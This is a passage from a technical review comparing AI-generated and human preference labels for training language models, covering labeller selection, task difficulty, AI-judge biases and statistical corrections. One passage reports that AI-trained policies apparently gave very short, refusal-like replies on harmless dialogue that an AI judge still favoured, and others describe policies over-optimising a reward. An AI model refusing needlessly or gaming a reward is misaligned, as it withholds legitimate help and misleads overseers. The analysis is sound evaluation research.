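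The quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers also matters. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, the trained policy improved as the average gap grew, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. When the gap is wide, many labellers will pick the same answer, so the choice of labeller will make little difference in an experiment with such pairs. Pairs of answers closer in quality would be a harder test, although the policy might also learn less from them.

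These results conflict with the ShareGPT experiments in one respect. Geng and colleagues found that preference training on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model improved their starting model more than fine-tuning it on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. They caution that the starting model had already learned from strong examples, some written by people or GPT-4o, so fine-tuning it on more strong answers may have helped less. However, Sharma and colleagues found that feedback added little when the starting model had already learned from strong examples.

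The two teams used different starting models, datasets and tests, and any of these could explain the conflict. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare answers, so a model trained to copy that judge's answers should do well on it. Imitating the judge's style is less likely to raise scores on mathematics and knowledge benchmarks. It is too early to say that fine-tuning on a strong model's answers generally makes AI feedback unnecessary.

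In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning it on its own answers instead lowered the score to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. The gain was small, but like direct RLAIF on helpfulness, the method did not require a model better than the policy.

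### Choosing the labellers before seeing the results

Changing the labeller can sometimes change whether human or AI labels appear to work better. Afzali and colleagues also compared human labels with their small models' labels on the TL;DR dataset, using a method that Tao and Li proposed in 2025. They tested policies of four sizes and measured how often a separate reward model scored each policy's response above its SFT model's response.

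| Labeller and policies | Human labels, average | Small model's labels, average |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (labeller of 125 million parameters) | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (labeller of 500 million parameters) | 58.1% | 58.7% |

Human labels did better than AI labels at all four sizes of OPT model, but the two were about equal with Qwen models. The policies changed along with the labellers, and each result again came from a single training run, so the labeller may not be the only reason for the difference. Even so, a paper that tested only one of these model families would have reached a different conclusion from one that tested only the other.

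Researchers who try several labellers and publish the best one can create an apparent advantage even if all the labellers are equally good. If five AI labellers each produce a policy exactly as good as the RLHF policy, and raters make 600 independent comparisons for each, every measured win rate has a standard error of about two points. The best of the five will average about 52.4%, and there is a 12% chance that at least one will appear significantly better than human feedback, compared with 2.5% for a single labeller chosen in advance. The same problem arises with prompts, training settings and starting models. Lee and colleagues reported results for their small labeller as well as the large one, which makes their tie on summarisation more credible than a result from a single labeller would be.

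A better comparison would name its labellers, prompts and starting models before training and report every result. At least one labeller should be no stronger than the policy, and one should come from a different developer, because models from the same family may share the same biases. For each labeller, the researchers should also fine-tune a policy on that labeller's own answers, to measure how much training on its preferences adds beyond copying it. They should train more than one policy on each set of labels to separate the labeller's effect from random variation between training runs.

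Testing several AI labellers would show whether AI feedback matches human feedback in general or only when the labeller is well chosen. The comparison also needs more than one group of human annotators. If researchers try five AI labellers but use a single set of human labels from an old dataset, AI feedback has five times as many chances to do well.

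## How the choice of tasks and examples changes the result

The short summaries and everyday conversations in the Google study suit an AI labeller because the prompt contains nearly everything it needs to make a choice. The equal ratings for AI and human feedback on these tasks are weaker evidence that the two would match on work that requires reading a long document, knowing a profession or checking a fact.

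### Why summaries and everyday questions suit an AI labeller

OpenAI built the TL;DR data for labellers with no special knowledge. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that the general population could understand, and dropped any post longer than 512 tokens. About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships. In one, a 20-year-old asks for tips on a first date at the beach. A labeller can judge a summary of that post by comparing a sentence or two with three short paragraphs, and can easily spot faults such as a missing question or a garbled sentence.

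Lee and colleagues tried adding a worked example to PaLM 2 L's plain summarisation prompt ten times, with a new random example each time. The best of the ten only matched the agreement with annotators that the prompt had achieved without an example. They suggest that the model may already have understood summarisation and helpfulness well enough for examples to distract it. On harmlessness, however, two examples raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%, perhaps because the crowdworkers' idea of harm was harder to infer from a short instruction.

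PaLM 2 L made mistakes even with the whole source in the prompt. In one post, the writer worries because their girlfriend hasn't started college yet. One summary mentions her "lack of college graduation", and the model marked it down for claiming that she *had* graduated. With a long contract, the model would have many more chances to make such a mistake, and a person checking the labels would find it harder to notice.

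### How an easy task hides differences between labellers

Suppose that a share $s$ of the pairs is so clear that any competent labeller gets them right, and that a labeller is right on a share $p$ of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$A = s + (1-s)\,p$$

Suppose two labellers get every clear pair right, but on unclear pairs a good one is right with probability $p = 0.9$ and a mediocre one with $p = 0.6$. If 80% of the pairs are clear, their labels are 98% and 92% accurate. If only 20% are clear, their labels are 92% and 68% accurate. Gao's team found that training still works fairly well with error rates below 30%, so both labellers would probably produce similar policies on the easier task. A tie on that task would show that both kinds of feedback were adequate, but not that they were equally good.

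Many of the summary pairs in the TL;DR data are fairly easy to judge. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with the poster's own, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy. A third of the roughly 64,700 comparisons used to train OpenAI's final reward models were of the easier type, and about 13% were of the harder type.

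One hard pair of summaries described a post by a bride whose mother had left when she was 14. She was afraid of crying while shopping for a dress with her future mother-in-law, and her bridal party was also causing problems. One summary covered both worries but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying. Four workers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

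Pairs in which neither choice is clearly wrong still matter, because a policy that has stopped making obvious mistakes has mostly close calls left to learn from. Some of the disagreements were about more than taste, since the researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. Careful human feedback might therefore beat quick labels, whether from humans or AI, on the close pairs, where the Google study had the least power to detect such an advantage.

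OpenAI avoided an even easier task, summarising news articles. On a standard news dataset, annotators rated the first three sentences of each article 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries. A policy could do well on that dataset by copying, which worked poorly on Reddit posts.

### The confidence filter

PaLM 2 L's 78% agreement on summaries was measured only on pairs that the human annotator had rated 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale, the most confident ratings. Lee and colleagues compare it with the 73–77% agreement among people. OpenAI's team calculated that figure without filtering for confidence, and left out only pairs on which someone had expressed indifference.

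OpenAI's paper contains a closer benchmark. For each annotator, the researchers estimated how confident a rating had to be for such ratings to match the researchers' own choices 80% of the time on average. By that measure, PaLM 2 L was two points behind people rather than slightly ahead. The gap means little, because OpenAI set a separate threshold for each annotator while Google used the same one for everybody.

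The filter probably removed most of the pairs. Lee's team sampled 15% of the training data, which is about 13,800 pairs if the training split contained all 92,000, and only 3,000 to 4,000, roughly a quarter, remained after filtering. If the model matched annotators on 78% of those and, say, 68% of the rest, its overall agreement would be 70.5%, below the human range.

Lee and colleagues disclosed the filter and said that it followed OpenAI's evaluation procedure. OpenAI did filter its validation data by confidence, but it did so to choose reward models. The filter makes summarisation look easier for AI than dialogue, because the dialogue pairs weren't filtered by confidence. It doesn't undermine the raters' judgements of the finished policies, because the reward models learned from the full training data.

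Collecting several votes on each pair would allow a fairer comparison. Huang and colleagues point out that standard training methods treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. A single agreement rate also combines the two, which researchers could avoid by reporting agreement separately for unanimous and divided pairs.

### The dataset that dropped out

Lee's team dropped the Stanford Human Preferences dataset because neither AI nor human feedback brought a meaningful gain after length correction. Including it would have broadened the test considerably, because it contains 385,000 preferences between answers that people wrote in 18 subreddits, on subjects including cooking, engineering, law and medicine.

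The human labels in this dataset are unusual because researchers at Stanford inferred them from Reddit scores. Earlier comments usually get more votes because more people see them, so if a later comment has the higher score, readers probably preferred it. But readers can see the current score, which influences their votes, and the researchers warn that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the more factual one.

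A 3-billion-parameter model learned to predict 72–73% of the labels, so they are not just noise. If Reddit users tend to reward longer answers, both policies may mainly have learned to write more, and correcting for length would then remove the gain. Truncation is another possible cause, because examples in the dataset run to about 10,000 tokens, while the reward models in the Google study accepted 1,024 tokens of context and 128 of response. Lee and colleagues give no figures for this dataset, so neither explanation can be checked.

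The Google researchers disclosed the failure, but only in a sentence. Dropping the dataset gave AI feedback no advantage over human feedback, since neither worked. Counting it as another tie would have overstated the case for parity, because two policies that have barely improved on the same starting model should perform about equally. The failure does limit the Google results, for both methods, to tasks on which preference training improves the model, and this dataset shows that it doesn't always do so.

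Stanford's researchers also found that a model trained on preferences from one subreddit is poor at predicting preferences in an unrelated one, for example when it learns from cooking questions and is tested on questions about cars. Transfer can be better for summaries. OpenAI's models, trained only on Reddit, wrote news summaries nearly as good as the references. Whether a result carries over to a new subject therefore seems to depend on the task, and a tie between AI and human feedback on relationship posts is a poor basis for predicting a tie on engineering questions.

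### Where human and AI labels part

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared human, AI and mixed labels on both TL;DR and HH. GPT-4o supplied the AI labels. The researchers made one mixture by replacing a random 6–7% of the AI labels with human ones, and another by using about as many human labels on pairs they chose deliberately. They trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge to compare each policy with the SFT model.

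| Labels | Win rate over SFT, TL;DR | Win rate over SFT, HH |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| AI plus random human labels | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| AI plus targeted human labels | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| All human | 60.2% | 55.7% |

On summaries, AI labels came within a point of human ones, much as in the Google study. On HH they trailed by 6.5 points, and the policy trained on AI labels was no better than the SFT model. This conflicts with the tie Google's raters reported for helpful dialogue. The table gives only one figure for HH, so we can't tell whether requests for help or attempts to provoke harm account for the gap. In experiments by Afzali's team, small models' labels beat the original human ones on the harmless part of HH but not on the helpful part.

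Xu's human labels may also have been better than Google's. One of the team's reward models matched 91.8% of the HH test labels, which is hard to explain if those labels were the crowdworkers' original choices, because Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with those choices. The team may have used a cleaner version of the data, in which case AI feedback was compared with better human feedback. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer labeller might narrow the gap, but even a more capable model cannot reflect a particular group's tastes unless someone describes them.

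The targeted mixture depends on finding the pairs that the AI probably mislabelled. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the AI labels and ranked the pairs by how strongly its scores supported each label. Pairs with strong support were usually labelled correctly. The researchers reversed the labels that the scores contradicted most strongly, and used human labels for the doubtful pairs ranked just above those. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, together with the AI labels that seemed reliable, and repeated the process.

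Without human labels, five rounds of this procedure raised accuracy on HH only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With them, accuracy reached 87.7%. The reward model could find suspicious labels, but people had to supply the correct ones. On TL;DR, random human labels added only 0.6 points to Xu's win rate, while targeted ones added 3.1. This may help to explain why Google's equal mixture of human and AI labels brought no benefit.

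The targeted mixture even beat the full set of human labels on both datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute this to removing noisy pairs, which they did not do for the all-human policy. A fairer test would clean the human labels in the same way. The experiment is stronger evidence for having humans label the difficult pairs than for the view that mixed labels are better than human ones.

### Expert subjects, factual accuracy and other languages

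Lee and colleagues urge extreme caution about using AI labels in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, where the labels could pass on a model's biases and training could amplify them. They write that human experts trained to apply strict policies should remain the gold standard in these fields.

Expertise matters for evaluation as well as labelling. If two answers recommend different doses of a drug, a rater without medical training may choose the clearer one, and so may an AI labeller that lacks medical knowledge. The two would then agree, and the resulting policy would get good ratings, even though nobody had checked the dose. Stanford's dataset includes about 23,000 preferences from a legal advice forum and 7,000 from a medical one, but these come from readers' votes, so even a successful experiment on them would not have compared AI feedback with expert feedback.

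Factual accuracy can be hard to judge even for summaries. Lee's team had annotators rank RLHF and RLAIF summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy had written them. The scores did not differ significantly. But with 70 examples, a win rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in how often the two policies invented details.

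The TL;DR and HH data are in English, so neither the Google study nor Xu's experiment tests AI feedback in other languages. A labeller trained on little text in a language may miss an awkward phrase or an insult that a native speaker would notice. But the policy may also be weak in that language, which would make its errors easier for the labeller to detect. The net effect is hard to predict from English results.

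### Predicting agreement on a new task

The difference in quality between the two responses is the feature with the most direct evidence. When the same people judged the same kind of text, OpenAI's agreement rates were about 15 points higher on the easiest comparisons than on the hardest. A short source and a low need for expertise should also help, for the reasons above, but none of these experiments varied either one while keeping the rest of the task the same.

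The subjectivity of the task also matters. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale from the observable, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, to those that draw on people's own beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. If annotators disagree about a count, someone has made an error, but disagreement about sexism may reflect real differences between groups of users. Kraus and Kroll consider even "What is a good meeting summary?" a subjective question. On subjective tasks, an AI labeller or a small group of annotators can match the majority and still misrepresent a large minority.

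A developer can test AI feedback on a new task before relying on it by having several people and the AI labeller judge the same few hundred pairs of responses. Some of the pairs would come from the current policy, and every judgement would be kept, including uncertain ones. If the AI disagrees with people no more often than they disagree with each other, it is a reasonable candidate for the task. With 300 pairs and agreement of around 75%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the test can detect a large shortfall in agreement but not a small one.

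## When an AI judge shares the biases that were trained in

Paying people to compare trained policies is slow and expensive, so several newer studies of human and AI labels use an AI judge instead. Random mistakes by the judge would only add noise to the result. Mistakes that the judge shares with the AI labeller are more serious, because training has already pushed the policy towards whatever the labeller wrongly rewarded, and the judge would wrongly reward it too.

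### How a shared bias turns a tie into a win

Suppose an AI labeller slightly prefers something people don't care about, such as a closing sentence that offers further help. When only one response in a pair has such a sentence, the labeller picks that response more often than people would. The reward model learns to score the sentence highly, and reinforcement learning makes the policy write it more often. Training can greatly amplify such a preference. In Geng's experiment with section headings, a preference for three headings over two produced a model that wrote 81. If an AI judge that also prefers the closing sentence then compares the finished policies, it counts the sentence as an improvement.

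Imagine that people rate two policies as equally good, one trained on AI labels and the other on human labels. The first adds the closing sentence to 60% of its responses and the second to 30%. The judge picks the response that alone has the sentence and otherwise tosses a coin. Only the AI-trained policy's response has it in 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of comparisons, and only the other policy's response has it in 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. The judge splits the remaining 46% evenly, so the AI-trained policy's win rate is

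$$0.6 \times 0.7 + \frac{0.46}{2} = 0.65$$

This lead is about as large as the one that Google's raters gave each trained policy over the SFT model on helpful dialogue, yet people see no difference between the two policies. If the policies show the feature in shares $p$ and $q$ of their responses, the general result is

$$W = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to half a percentage point, but the estimate is still 65%. Comparing each policy with the SFT model doesn't remove it either, because the two win rates will differ by the same 15 points however often the SFT model writes the sentence.

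Real judges' choices depend on many things, so the effect should usually be smaller. If the sentence decided only a third of the comparisons in which only one response had it, and the judge chose at random in the rest, the win rate would be 55%. Over 1,000 comparisons, that would still look like a clear win.

The error can also favour the policy trained on human labels, because an AI judge favours whichever policy shows more of the features it overvalues. Annotators have their own habits, and a policy trained on their choices may learn some of those features.

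### Position bias

Researchers can easily measure position bias by swapping the two responses and asking the model again. Lee and colleagues found that position drove the choice in 18% of pairs for PaLM 2 L, 21% for PaLM 2 S and 56% for PaLM 2 XS. In those pairs, the large model chose the first summary 94% of the time, while the two smaller ones chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. Models from one family can therefore have opposite biases, and researchers can't correct for a model's bias without measuring it.

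Position bias matters most if one policy's response always comes first. If two policies were equally good, the one shown first would win about 58% of the time with a judge like PaLM 2 L and about 23% with one like PaLM 2 XS. Showing every pair in both orders removes this advantage, but the pairs decided by position then count as ties. If a policy would win 65% of the remaining pairs, its measured win rate would be 62% with the large model and only 57% with the extra-small one.

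Unlike the closing sentence, position bias can't be learned by a policy. The reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't reward a response for coming first or second. A labeller's position bias makes the labels noisier, and a judge's makes the evaluation less sensitive, but the two can't combine to create a false lead as long as the judge sees both orders.

Rating each response separately avoids the problem altogether. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, compared such ratings with direct choices, using 1,000 test pairs for each task. For the ratings, they counted the response with the higher score as the preferred one. For the choices, they measured agreement with human labels in each order and averaged the two figures. These are the results for three of the models they tested:

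| Model | Method | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Separate ratings | 76.1% | 73.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4 | Direct choices | 72.9% | 73.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Separate ratings | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Direct choices | 72.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | Separate ratings | 75.0% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | Direct choices | 71.4% | 71.2% | 67.2% |

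Separate ratings agreed with people more often in every case, though the margin for GPT-4 on helpful dialogue was negligible. Part of the advantage comes from the scoring method. When a model chooses by position, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair contributes 50%. Lee's team averaged the model's probabilities across the two orders before choosing a winner, so a more confident answer in one order could decide the result. Position alone seems unlikely to explain why GPT-4's agreement on harmlessness fell by more than 23 points. Whatever the cause, the wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model. Rating responses separately does not reduce biases towards features of the text itself.

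### Length and style

A policy can learn to write longer responses, and a judge can reward it for their length. He and colleagues trained a Qwen2 policy with 7 billion parameters on feedback from Qwen2 72B. They also trained a policy on the original human labels with DPO. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's responses with the starting model's. The table gives each policy's win rate and average response length in characters.

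| Training | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, DPO | 67% (160) | 81% (275) | 78% (115) |
| AI choices, DPO | 78% (207) | 90% (654) | 84% (45) |
| AI ratings, RLOO | 80% (162) | 88% (379) | 85% (49) |
| AI ratings, best of four | 98% (409) | 88% (502) | 84% (51) |
| AI ratings, direct advantage regression | 98% (250) | 93% (362) | 86% (51) |

RLOO is a variant of REINFORCE. "Best of four" means repeatedly fine-tuning the policy on the highest-rated of four responses. Direct advantage regression, the method He's team proposes, fine-tunes on all the sampled responses but gives more weight to those rated above the policy's average for the same prompt. It also limits drift from both the starting model and the latest version of the policy.

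All the AI-trained policies in the table beat the human-trained one on this measure. The labels are only one possible reason, because the AI-trained policies learned from fresh samples of their own outputs, while the human-trained policy learned from a fixed dataset.

A win rate can reveal little about length. The two summarisation policies with 98% win rates wrote summaries averaging 409 and 250 characters. He and colleagues regard the longer summaries as a sign that training had over-optimised the reward, but the judge rated both policies equally highly. On helpful dialogue, the policy trained on AI choices wrote more than twice as much as the one trained on human choices. The judge may have favoured the extra content, the extra length or both.

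On harmless dialogue, the AI-trained policies' responses were less than half as long as the human-trained policy's, and the judge still preferred them. They averaged about fifty characters, roughly the length of "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that request." The averages don't show how many responses were refusals, but a reply that short has little room for an explanation. If Qwen2 72B and GPT-4 Turbo both favoured brief refusals, that would be another shared bias.

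Length correction, the usual remedy, removes only the effect that the regression can attribute to length. A closing sentence of six words changes the length very little, so most of the false lead in the earlier example would remain. Length correction may also erase part of a real improvement when a longer answer wins because it covers a point the shorter one missed. People also favour longer responses to some extent, so only the part of an AI judge's preference that exceeds theirs counts as bias.

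### Self-preference and related models

AI judges also tend to favour text like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour the text they generate. A judge that prefers its own answers may simply write better ones, so self-preference has to be measured against an independent standard of quality. For example, if a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and people pick the same answers 60% of the time, self-preference can account for at most the ten-point difference, and some of that may be due to length or formatting.

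In comparisons of human and AI labels, the judge seldom reads its own writing, because both policies start from the same SFT model and the labels only record which of two texts was preferred. Self-preference can still enter indirectly if the labeller's choices steer the policy towards the labeller's own style and the judge is the same model or a closely related one. A related model might be another version from the same developer or a model trained on the labeller's output. Researchers call this preference leakage. It is probably stronger when the policy trains on text that the labeller wrote, since a full answer carries far more of a model's style than a choice between two answers.

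In the ShareGPT experiments by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 was the critic as well as the judge. Its judgements may have been biased towards both the policies trained to imitate its answers and those trained on its preferences, so the experiments can't show how people would have ranked the two methods.

Choosing a judge from a different developer reduces this risk, but models from different developers still have a lot in common. He and colleagues measured how closely models' ratings of the same responses agreed. Qwen2 72B's ratings correlated at 0.80 with GPT-4's, 0.79 with Llama 3.1 405B's and 0.69 with a trained reward model's scores. The researchers treated the other models' ratings as a stand-in for the truth and took the high correlations as a sign of accuracy. However, two models that both overvalued confident, well-formatted answers would also agree closely. Telling accuracy from shared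 bias would require human ratings of the same responses.

### An unrelated judge and edited human labels

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones, using a judge from a different developer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to limit self-preference. The human labels that did better in this comparison had been edited. Xu's team trained a reward model on all the annotators' original labels, then reversed every label that the model's scores contradicted, which changed 25% of the HH labels and 20% of the TL;DR labels. They treated the edited labels as the truth throughout, including when they added human labels to the mixtures. They also trained policies on the unedited labels, which gives a more direct comparison with AI feedback.

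| Labels | Win rate over SFT, TL;DR | Win rate over SFT, HH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| Original human labels | 59.4% | 51.0% |
| Human labels edited by a reward model | 60.2% | 55.7% |

AI feedback trails the original labels by only 0.2 points on TL;DR and 1.8 points on HH. Each win rate comes from about 4,000 test prompts and has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance could explain both gaps. The TL;DR result therefore supports the tie in the Google study, using a different labeller, training method and kind of evaluator. But it depends on the labeller, because labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini gave a win rate of only 56.4%. The HH result is little evidence for or against parity, since neither policy clearly improved on the SFT model.

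Xu and colleagues take the higher scores for the edited labels as evidence that the reward model corrected more mistakes than it introduced. This is plausible, given how noisy the HH labels are. But a reward model learns the most common preferences in its data, so using its scores to edit labels also removes sincere minority choices. The judge was told to give the ranking that most people would give, which would favour a policy trained on the more common preferences. We can't tell from the win rates how much of the gain came from each cause.

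Xu's team reports matching full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort. However, a model trained on the entire human dataset had checked the few human labels in their targeted mixture. A developer starting without that dataset would get raw human judgements, including mistakes, and might gain less.

The judge and the labeller also had different instructions. To counter a preference for long answers, the researchers told Claude, the judge, to favour replies that were as concise as possible. GPT-4o's labelling instructions for HH covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness but not concision. If GPT-4o's labels had trained the policy to write longer answers, the judge would have penalised those answers under a rule missing from the labelling instructions, much as Anthropic's evaluators penalised evasion under new instructions. Xu and colleagues give no response lengths, so the size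 of any such effect is unknown.

An unrelated judge can still disagree badly with people, as the AI judge did in Galatolo and Beloucif's small test.

### When an AI judge acts before the human raters

An AI judge still influences a human evaluation if it helped choose which policies people see. In the Google study, Lee's team used an off-the-shelf language model to help pick one of four versions of each policy. All four had scored well with that policy's own reward model.

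The procedure was the same for human and AI feedback, but its effects may have differed. The versions of the RLHF policy had been selected by a reward model trained on human labels, and the AI judge could detect faults that this reward model had missed. The versions of the RLAIF policy had been selected by a reward model trained on another language model's labels. If that language model and the judge shared a bias, the judge might have favoured the version that exploited it most. Human raters would then have seen a worse version than they could have, so this step may have put AI feedback at a disadvantage.

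The effect was probably small. Suppose the four versions' true win rates with human raters had a standard deviation of two points. A perfect judge would choose a version about two points better than the average of the four, and a useless judge would do no better than that average. If the judge were perfect for one kind of feedback and useless for the other, the comparison would shift by only about two points. A shift of that size could hide or create differences as small as those on summarisation and helpfulness, but it is far too small to explain the 12-point gap in harmless rates.

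### Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

Researchers can also measure an AI judge's bias and subtract it. They let the judge decide every comparison and ask people to decide a random sample of the same ones. If $W$ stands for a win rate, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{W} = W_{\text{AI, all}} - \left(W_{\text{AI, sample}} - W_{\text{human, sample}}\right)$$

In the earlier example, the judge's estimate might be 65% on 10,000 comparisons. If people judged 500 of them and split evenly, while the judge's estimate on those 500 was also 65%, the correction would be 15 points and the corrected estimate would be 50%. This method has a considerable advantage over length correction because it works without anyone knowing that a closing sentence caused the bias.

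The corrected estimate can be less precise than the human sample alone. The 500 human judgements have a standard error of 2.2 points. If the judge's choices were unrelated to people's, as in the example, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 3.1 points, and the researchers would do better without the judge. If the judge disagreed with people on only 10% of pairs, with a bias of five points, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points, equivalent to about 1,100 human judgements. At 25% disagreement, close to the rate for many of the models above, the gain disappears. More refined versions of the method recover some of it by giving the human judgements more weight.

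Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training labels. Their simpler method starts with the DPO loss on a large AI-labelled dataset. It then has the AI label a small human-labelled dataset as well, and uses the difference between the two sets of labels to correct the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI data}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human data}} w_i\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

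Here $N$ and $n$ are the numbers of AI-labelled and human-labelled pairs, $\hat z_i$ is the AI's label for a pair, $z_i$ is the human label, and $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences between the two sets of responses. It is the pair's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses, divided by its probability under whatever produced the human-labelled ones.

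The main assumption is that the human-labelled data cover the kinds of responses found in the AI-labelled data. Suppose the closing sentence appears in 60% of the AI-labelled responses but only 5% of the human-labelled ones. A response with the sentence is then 12 times as common in the AI-labelled data, and a pair in which both responses have it is 144 times as common. Such a pair gets a very large weight, so a few human choices could determine much of the correction. If the sentence never appears in the human-labelled data, no weighting can correct the AI's preference for it. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it will reproduce any faults in the annotators' instructions.

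In their main tests, Xia and colleagues simulated AI labels by reversing 40% of the true labels at random, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. On summaries, with nearly deterministic sampling, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels had a win rate of 65.0% against reference summaries. The corrected method reached 78.8%, closing about 90% of the gap to the 80.4% achieved with all the true labels. Results on HH were similar.

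Random reversals are the easy case because they don't push the policy towards any particular feature. In a more realistic test on dialogue, a small Qwen3 model supplied the AI labels and a larger one stood in for people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The corrected method raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when all the labels came from the larger model, so it closed only about 60% of the gap. The larger model also judged the finished policies, so the test shows that the correction can move a policy towards the preferences of the model that supplies the trusted labels. A judge independent of that model, preferably human, is needed to confirm that the responses are better.

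## What blind human evaluations show

In a blind evaluation, raters do not know which training method produced each response, so their expectations about human or AI feedback cannot affect their ratings. Blinding matters most when researchers judge their own models, and OpenAI's team hid the models' names when it compared rule-based rewards with human feedback. Lee and colleagues describe only one of their tests as blind, a check on summaries of 70 posts, and do not say whether the main ratings were blind. This omission is probably a minor weakness, because raters with no stake in either method have little reason to favour one.

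Blinding hides which method produced an output, but raters can still see differences in style. If one policy writes longer summaries than another, a rater who likes long summaries will still rank them higher.

### How much of the gain comes from length

The summaries that Google's raters saw averaged 164 characters for RLAIF, 161 for RLHF and 132 for the SFT model. To estimate how the policies would have compared at equal lengths, Lee's team fitted a logistic regression for each pair of policies. For policies A and B, it has the form

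$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\left(a + b\,\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two responses in characters, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Fitting finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that best predict the raters' choices. The length-corrected win rate is the prediction when the ratio is 1, which is $\sigma(a+b)$.

For example, $a=-1.83$ and $b=2.19$ would roughly reproduce the RLAIF result on summaries. With these values, the formula gives a win rate of 71% at the average lengths (a length ratio of 1.24), about 64% for a summary 10% longer than the SFT model's, and 59% at equal lengths.

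| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On summaries, the correction lowers each policy's win rate over the SFT model by 12 points, more than half of its gain above 50%, so the two policies remain close to each other. The correction changes little on helpful dialogue.

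Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes the regression accurately estimates how length affects preferences. They would rather train all the policies to write responses of similar length. The head-to-head figure of 47% also looks odd, because the two policies' summaries differed by only three characters on average. If length mattered as much here as in the comparison with the SFT model, the correction should have moved the result by about one point, but it moved it by three.

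If Lee's team corrected for length with a plain ratio, as they describe, the small corrected lead for human labels could be an artefact, and the corrected win rates over the SFT model may be slightly too low. For example, two equally good policies might each write 150 characters for half of the posts and 100 for the other half, but never the same length for the same post. If the longer summary wins 65% of the time, each policy wins 50% overall. The ratio of the first policy's length to the second's is 1.5 for half of the posts and 0.67 for the rest, and a regression that fits both groups exactly predicts a 47% win rate for the first policy at a ratio of 1. Inverting the ratio would give the second policy the 47% instead. Stiennon's team used the logarithm of the ratio, which treats the two policies symmetrically and would give 50% here.

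*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to controlling length during training. In each batch, PaLM 2 L chose between pairs of answers from the current policy, and a DPO update followed immediately. The researchers trained three policies for helpful dialogue this way, changing only what they told PaLM 2 L to prefer. Human raters then scored the policies' answers from 1 to 5.

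| Labeller told to prefer | Average length in tokens | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | about 120 | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short answers | about 90 | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short answers | about 40 | 3.26 |

The SFT model scored 3.19, so asking for very short answers removed nearly all of the improvement. Raters may like longer answers, or a 40-token answer may leave out advice that people need. Neither the scores nor a regression can separate these explanations, but the scores do suggest that length can matter a great deal on helpful dialogue. Lee's correction may have been small on that task because the trained policies' answers were not much longer than the SFT model's.

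### What it takes to show that two policies are equal

Lee's team found that the head-to-head win rates did not differ significantly from 50%. This can mean that the policies are equally good or that the test had too few comparisons to detect a difference. With 500 independent comparisons, a measured win rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.4 points either way, so the true rate could easily be 46% or 54%.

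Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes there is a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. The researchers first choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. With a margin of five points, they must show that the true win rate is above 45% and below 55%. They do this by checking that the 90% confidence interval around the result lies entirely between those limits. The interval is 90% because there are two tests, one for each limit, and each allows a 5% chance of error.

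The number of comparisons needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

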